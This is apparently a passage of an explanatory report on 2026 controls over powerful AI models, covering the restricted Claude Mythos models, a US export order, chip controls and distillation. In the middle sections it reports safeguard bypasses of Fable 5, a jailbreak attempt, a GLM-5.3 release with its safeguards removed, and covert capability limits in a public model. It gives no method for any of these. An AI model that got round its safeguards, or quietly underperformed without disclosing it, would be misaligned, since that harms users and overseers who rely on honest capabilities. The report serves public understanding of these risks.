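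Demand grew more slowly than Inman expected, and he later said the damage to intelligence had been less than he had feared. His worries were not necessarily groundless, since export limits and weak standards probably helped keep strong encryption out of ordinary products for much of the time between the publication of RSA in 1977 and the relaxation of 2000. In that sense the controls gave the NSA some extra years, but they also left businesses with weaker protection. Inman now thinks he should have asked how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect companies' information. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) cites an earlier review of scientific secrecy, which warned that secrecy would eventually weaken American technology and with it national security.

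Hellman regrets how he reached his decision to publish. He still thinks most of what he did was right, but he says he was listening to his ego and that the result could have been as bad as inventing nuclear weapons.

### What the Constitution lets a government classify

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. It makes courts especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a government order that forbids someone to publish. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

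In 1979, the US government persuaded a district court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether an idea that a private person works out can be secret from the moment it is conceived. The Bernstein case also left no binding precedent, so the Constitution did not by itself end the controls on encryption. The government relaxed them partly because it might lose in court, but also because companies were losing sales and strong encryption software was already available abroad.

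Writing in September 2025, before the 2026 American export order on AI models, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint and to demand hard evidence of danger. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government could point to what such weapons had done. They saw no comparable demonstration for AI, and no clear precedent that a speculative risk, even one to human survival, would justify a restraint. They think university research would have the strongest protection and commercial research might have less.

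A licence for releasing AI models would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher think it could survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government had to justify each refusal. Courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does, including restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. Mark and Scher also think free speech protection probably does not cover model weights, which they compare to object code, the compiled form of a program that instructs a machine. The appeals court did not extend Bernstein's protection to object code.

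## Restricting access to Claude Mythos and its successors, 2026

When the American government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, no court had finally decided whether it could require a licence for code. In June 2026 it required one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, AI models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. This was the first known licence requirement for particular AI models. Anthropic had been limiting access to an earlier version of Mythos since April because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software.

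### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, as would more than 40 others that build or maintain such software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use for the participants.

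General Groves had counted on a twenty-year nuclear monopoly, but Anthropic planned from the start for its lead to end. It wrote that such capabilities would soon proliferate, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. An attacker can exploit a flaw only until someone fixes it, so a head start for defenders could leave fewer flaws for attackers to exploit with later models.

A company that holds back a model because the model is powerful also advertises that power, so independent tests matter. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

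The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The model failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

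Anthropic kept the model's weights and the details of unfixed flaws secret. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the text, but people can use it later to check that nobody has altered the text. Submission dates served a similar purpose in the physicists' plan of 1939.

But the announcement showed that such a model could be built. Anthropic also explained that the model's hacking ability came from its general skill at coding and reasoning. Rivals were already trying to improve both, so they could expect to develop the same ability without knowing how Anthropic had trained Mythos.

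Unauthorised users may also have reached Mythos Preview, according to a headline in *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the aggregator FeedBagel. If so, the breach was less serious than a theft of the model's weights would have been, because a developer can cut off an intruder's access.

### From a voluntary framework to a worldwide shutdown

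Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* also links Mythos Preview to the Trump administration's new interest in overseeing AI. On 21 May the president rejected a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

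On 2 June he signed a weaker version. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models' cyber abilities are advanced enough for them to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. On the same day Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing.

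On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A defender's question about a software flaw often looks like an attacker's, so Anthropic set the classifiers broadly enough that they also catch many harmless requests. It expected this to affect fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

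The public could therefore use a model with the abilities of Mythos, and only safeguards blocked the dangerous ones. Before the release, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a range of blocked abilities), but Anthropic acknowledged that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

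More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the next day to negotiate. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, lifting the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for a few days some organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the safer one. This makes more sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were.

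Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on rules for releasing these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. On the same day, the director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

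### The two accounts of the grounds

In his first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he did not explain why he thought so. The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

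Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done this evaluation, he said such work belonged elsewhere in the department and named its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

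Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

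Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier. By the company's own figures, it blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic's account is the more specific of the two, and other companies could check much of it by running the same comparison. If it is right, the Amazon report was poor grounds for withdrawing Fable 5, because anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it from models still on sale. The government might answer that it was worried about the next bypass. One narrow gap in the safeguards does not show there is a wide one, but a foreign intelligence service would have far more time to look for one than Amazon's researchers had.

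That argument would apply to every strong model with imperfect safeguards, yet the government singled out one company. The two were already in conflict. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company claimed that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. None of this proves that the order was a reprisal, but the suspicion was hard to dispel without published reasons.

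### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Other departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said they did not have to approve such a letter. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations, which allow a licence requirement if goods or knowledge might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

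Lawyers doubted that these powers were broad enough to restrict foreigners' use of Claude. A user abroad receives answers from Claude, but the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The law firm also found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to require a licence for every foreigner.

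The government's best reply is that, because of distillation, access to Claude's answers gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a program's object code to its source code, but the regulations exclude object code from the rule that treats showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. By the same reasoning, giving someone material from which they could laboriously extract a secret does not count as giving them the secret.

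Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit was filed and, as with encryption, no court had settled the question. The letter of 12 June lacked the clear standards that Mark and Scher thought a licensing system would need to survive in court. Anthropic does not object to such powers in principle and wants Congress to give the government a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases.

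The order also put pressure on companies to follow the voluntary framework of 2 June. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the framework.

### How long the lead lasted

In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed the industrial simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it did better than GPT-5.5, the latest model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI. But GPT-5.5 was close behind. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), the Institute had estimated in February that AI cyber abilities were doubling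 every 4.7 months, and both models were well above that trend.

Other evidence concerns developers further behind. In July the Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. Anthropic had forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Counting the Institute's estimate from the April announcement and Anthropic's forecast from its publication on 2 June gives these dates:

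| Who catches up | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with a somewhat weaker model | The Institute's tests | May 2026 |
| Developers of open-weight models | The Institute's estimate | August to November 2026 |
| Many other AI companies | Anthropic's forecast | December 2026 to June 2027 |

If GPT-5.5 counts as the second model with the capability, Anthropic's monopoly lasted about five weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. The monopoly could have been longer or shorter than that, because both companies had their models before outsiders tested them. Glasswing partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

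The date for open-weight models matters more for safety, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. It is also less certain, because the Institute's estimate describes the usual gap, while Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and may take longer to match. In August the Chinese company Z.ai made its own claim for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, but nobody has independently confirmed it, so it does not show that the gap has closed.

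### Staged access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Under staged access, a developer releases a model to a few vetted users first and to others later. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It said it expected to widen access within weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, starting with selected customers and limiting its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

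OpenAI delayed public access to all of GPT-5.6, while Anthropic released nearly all of Fable 5's capabilities to the public at once and withheld particular subjects. Anthropic's approach keeps more of a general-purpose model available, but it depends entirely on the safeguards, as the Amazon report showed. OpenAI used both approaches for Astra.

Anthropic chose its own partners in April, but less than ten weeks later it needed the government's permission to serve them. Control passed from the developer to the state faster than in wartime physics, where the change took about three years.

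The gap between the public and restricted models has changed as well. In April, people outside Project Glasswing simply had a weaker model. By autumn the difference lay mostly in the safeguards. Anthropic tests its models on 1,829 flaws that others have already published, and counts how many the model can rediscover. Its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives these results:

| Model | Who can use it | Flaws rediscovered |
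|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations | 78.3% |
| Opus 5.5, with safeguards switched off | The public, with safeguards on | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | 89.6% |

On this test, a publicly available model showed more of the dangerous ability than the restricted Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 then regained the lead, though Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations. Restricting the strongest model achieves little if the public already has one nearly as strong, so the safeguards on public models now matter more than who can use Mythos.

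Anthropic has loosened the restrictions since October. On 6 October it replaced invitation-only access with a three-tier application system open to any qualifying security team, and moved its Glasswing partners into one of the tiers. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Business customers outside the application system can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

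### Time for defenders and what it cost

On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, accepted the need for a head start (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). By early June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Anthropic reported in June that confirming flaws, telling the right people and getting fixes installed now took longer than finding the flaws. Restricting access for a few months helps only to the extent that this work gets done in that time.

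Brian Grinstead, an engineer at the browser maker Mozilla, says that each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. But he also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, so a program that one model has searched is not safe from the next. Defenders may therefore need early access to every new model, not just one. Mozilla is also well staffed and works closely with Anthropic, unlike most owners of old software.

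Restricting access leaves organisations outside Project Glasswing at a disadvantage. The project had about 200 members after the June expansion, while Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the best cyber tools. Outsiders benefit when a member repairs an operating system or browser they also use, but they get no help with software they wrote themselves, such as a hospital's booking system or a water company's controls.

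Limited access also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Most of the figures on Mythos come from Anthropic or its partners, and the AI Security Institute is the main exception. Public release does not necessarily solve this, because a tester who does not know that a model has hidden limits cannot tell whether it performs poorly because of them or because it lacks the ability. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" over such limits in its public model, and that the company withdrew them.

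Allies bore much of the burden of the June order. Ten days after Project Glasswing expanded to more than 15 countries, all foreign users lost access to Mythos 5. The exemption of 26 June restored access only for American institutions. *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), published on the personal website mythos.one, states that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organisations in September. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had treated Britain in much the same way. This time, British officials kept some access, since the AI Security Institute tested the 5.2 model before its release.

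The April restriction is easier to defend than the June order. It gave defenders a tool that attackers did not have, when no other model had matched it in the Institute's tests. The June order took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, while attackers could still use GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. The order also led to a stronger classifier and closer cooperation on testing, though officials might have obtained both by asking. Some European lawmakers concluded that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology they relied on and that Europe needed its own AI.

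## Chip controls, distillation and the race between the United States and China

The order of June 2026 restricted who could use two finished AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted the chips that Chinese companies need to train and run models of their own. General Groves tried something similar when he bought up uranium, but uranium turned out to be common, while advanced chips are very hard to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have kept those machines out of China since 2019. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that works on risks from AI, reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

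### What the chip rules cover

The first rules aimed to stop China from getting chips and supercomputer equipment that could help modernise its armed forces. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023, adding less capable chips, more kinds of chip-making equipment and more countries. The department also began judging chips by their computing performance relative to their size instead of how fast they exchange data with other chips, so manufacturers could no longer get a powerful chip under the limit by slowing its connections. Since December 2024, American rules have also covered the very fast memory that AI chips need, which China cannot make in sufficient quantity.

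The controls reached their widest formal scope in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and extended export controls to the weights of advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The older restrictions on China stayed in place.

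In January 2026 the administration loosened those too, by approving sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. Few sales followed, because Beijing wanted to protect the Chinese chip industry and told its AI companies to hold off. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" and said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

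Chinese companies found other sources of chips. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, which are meant for games and design work and fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers also brought in controlled chips. One network replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

### Renting computing power abroad

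Renting gave Chinese companies more American computing power than smuggling did. A company can train a model on chips in another country without owning or importing them. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Malaysia and Singapore. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

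That year, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips. They carried their training data on hard drives in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

The October 2023 rules banned exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China. They did not specify whether this covered a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies generally assumed it did not, especially after the Commerce Department decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

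On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule that closed most of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or has a parent headquartered, in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. Servers for these chips usually hold eight, so the engineers in Malaysia may have rented about three times the new limit.

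National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe several provisions that make the limit harder to evade:

- The department adds up computing power across linked data centres and counts access through intermediaries.
- Chips that are already in a data centre can also need authorisation if the operator starts renting them to a restricted company. Operators who already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
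- If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the department presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports monthly.

Because the licence applies to the chips, the department does not have to settle whether someone who uses a computer from abroad receives an export, a question the June order left open. The department also claims that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies involved. They had received some warning, since the department's guidance of May 2025 treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military use.

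The department can still approve large rentals under the new rule because, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), it will judge applications case by case. A Chinese company might also rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it might be enough to run finished models for customers. The new rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights.

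### How far behind China is

Analysts usually express the American lead as the number of months since the best American models scored as well as the best Chinese models do now. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several estimates, including one by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump giving a much higher figure.

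| Source | Lag behind the leading American models | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | May 2026 | Open-weight models |
| Mozilla | 3 to 6 months | September 2026 | Open-weight models |
| Donald Trump | "At least a year, maybe a year and a half" | September 2026 | None given |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Autumn 2026 | China's best models on dozens of tests |
| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | Autumn 2026 | The Chinese GLM-5.3 compared with Claude Opus 5.5 |
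| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | Late 2026 | A forecast that assumes less distillation and fewer chips |

The two lowest estimates are for open-weight models from any country. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also keep some of their models closed.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on when they are made, because models improve in jumps. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis soon ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer American models, as Chan and Castillo report for the Associated Press. The gap would have looked much smaller in July than in September.

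The choice of tests also affects the result. Chinese models do worse on cybersecurity than on many other tasks, and they fell slightly further behind when Artificial Analysis added tests to its index, including one for false statements. The figure of nine months describes what could happen if Chinese companies lose access to both rented chips and the answers of American models, and is not a test result.

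Trump did not explain how he arrived at a year or more. He could be right if he was counting models that American companies have built but not released, which outsiders cannot test. He gave the figure while explaining why he did not want to share the technology, and a large lead supported his case. Other estimates also suited the people who made them. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, described China as "nanoseconds behind" and wanted to sell it more chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and said every month counted, but he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. The measured estimates for 2026 all fall between three and seven months, so a lead of a year in released models is unlikely.

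Americans have misjudged a rival's progress before. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. It based this on what Soviet factories could produce, but in 1961 the Soviet Union had only four. A 2026 essay in Foreign Policy, retold by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, compares this "missile gap" with the belief that China will win the AI race unless American laboratories redouble their efforts. The comparison is loose, because the United States wrongly thought it was behind in missiles but really is ahead in AI. In both cases, though, Washington inferred its rival's intentions from that rival's capabilities.

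The essay argues that American officials are wrong to judge the race by the performance of the best models, because the Chinese government cares more about how widely people and factories use AI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear what these percentages measure. Chinese models are also popular abroad. In mid-September, seven of the nine most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese.

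Beijing also cares about having the best models, as well as the widest use of them. In 2017 Xi Jinping set out a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030, and in early 2025 he told technology executives to concentrate on it, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*.

### How distillation moves a model's abilities

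The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that, based on computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones, twice the gap measured on tests. 80,000 Hours attributes the smaller measured gap to distillation.

A company distils a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers and any reasoning it shows, so the stronger model's weights never leave the developer's computers. Each question costs little compared with the research and computing power used to build the stronger model.

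The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This fits the other figures, because a sixteenfold disadvantage is two fourfold disadvantages multiplied together. If each adds about six and a half months, removing one would cut the expected lag from 13 months to six and a half. But this does not prove that distillation explains the whole difference, because Chinese companies have many skilled researchers, and DeepSeek in particular has found ways to train models with fewer chips, which would also shorten the lag.

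Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In September, Anthropic accused two other companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of passing some of their users' requests to Claude. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint report that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from some of the most advanced American models. The agencies called this "aggressive, malicious and targeted".

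The Chinese government rejected these claims as "unfounded accusations" and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly on AI. It pointed out, correctly, that many companies use distillation. American developers, for example, can distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The American agencies complain specifically that Chinese companies got access without permission and used it to copy abilities the developers had restricted. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute calls the allegations contested. Anthropic's count of messages is evidence of heavy use, but it does not by itself show what Alibaba did with the answers.

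Developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's chain of thought, the text in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. A model trained on another's chain of thought can learn the steps that lead to a solution, but one trained only on the final answers has to work out those steps, which takes more computing power. American developers now obscure the reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek is already struggling with such measures.

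Hiding a model's reasoning cannot stop distillation altogether, because paying customers still receive answers and a rival can train on those. Honest customers also lose one way of checking how the model reached its conclusion.

Stolen weights would be far more valuable to a rival than recorded answers. The thief would have the whole model, including abilities that the developer's safeguards keep from customers, and hiding the model's reasoning from users would not protect the developer. Stolen training methods would also help the rival build its next model. The public accusations against Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot concern answers that the companies obtained by using the models, and they do not establish that anyone took weights or training methods.

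American policy had focused on chips and other inputs to AI. Lee observes that Washington now also has to treat the outputs of the best American models as technology transfer. Chip controls are less effective if a company without the chips can learn from a model that someone else trained on them.

### Whether the controls slow China or spur it on

The Wall Street Journal's account gives the best evidence that American pressure provoked a Chinese effort. In early 2024 many Chinese companies still relied on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and the United States had recently tightened its chip controls. That spring ten government agencies called one leading Chinese AI company in a single month, all urging it to develop Chinese models. Beijing relaxed its regulations, provided money and hurried to install computing power. Local governments offered researchers subsidised time in state data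 centres, some of which contained restricted American chips bought through underground channels. The internet regulator also loosened its rules for companies that wanted to train models abroad.

It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the controls. The American lead in AI also alarmed Chinese leaders, and they might have acted on that alone. Each government feared what the other would do with an advantage. Beijing believed that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to stop China's rise, and the chip controls must have looked like confirmation.

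The breakthrough that followed came mainly from a private company, DeepSeek, rather than from the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had paid for most of the work through his hedge fund. DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 and nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at a fraction of the cost, by its own account. The shortage of chips may have encouraged the company to use them more efficiently, but it could also learn from several years of American progress. Its success then brought more government support to the whole industry.

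Trump has argued that controls spur China to make its own chips. "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said of chips in November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Beijing's response to the H200 supports him to some extent. If Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying American chips to protect Chinese manufacturers, then a US export ban gives those manufacturers the same protection.

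Protection has not yet made Chinese chips competitive. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, can perform about 2 quadrillion simple calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can perform about 50 quadrillion when running models. Huawei's chip also has half as much memory and reads from it about a fifth as fast. Huawei could compensate by making far more chips, but it depends on foreign components. Only about 16 per cent of the AI chips it made in 2026 used Chinese memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes.

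DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, so the controls have started the shift to Chinese chips that their critics predicted, though slowly. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, and Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind".

There is also evidence that enforcement works. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Buyers may have replaced some of those purchases with rentals, which were still possible at the time. Since the new limits on renting, Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.3, has reportedly postponed releases because it cannot get enough computing power. This report covers only one company over a short period,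 and delayed releases do not show a lasting loss of ability.

The controls therefore seem to have slowed Chinese companies while giving them a reason to end their dependence on American chips. Whether this benefits the United States overall depends on when AI becomes most dangerous or most useful. A delay of a few months matters a great deal if the decisive advances come before Huawei catches up. If they come in the 2030s, the United States may have helped to create a competitor it can no longer restrict. People who expect rapid progress thus have more reason to support tight controls.

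### Chinese limits on Chinese models

China at first regulated AI more strictly than the United States did. Within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it restricted deepfakes, and soon afterwards introduced rules censoring what users could ask AI models and what the models could answer. At one point a company had to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions before offering a model to the public. Regulators later simplified this process under pressure from technology executives.

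By 2026 Chinese officials were also worried about cyberattacks. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that AI could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, and named Claude and GPT as examples. Chinese models had already raised the same concern. In August Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of what the model could do in cyber operations.

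Such a delay gives defenders only a little time. According to Minval, developers downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 1.4 million times. Within days, one of them published a version without its safeguards, describing it as a tool for security research. Zhipu could not have recalled those copies even on Beijing's orders, whereas Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 everywhere in June.

Alibaba has gone further and kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, so customers can use it only through Alibaba's service. It may have done so for commercial reasons, since China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But if other Chinese companies do the same, their best models will become easier to control and outsiders will know less about them.

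### The dialogue and the incident channel

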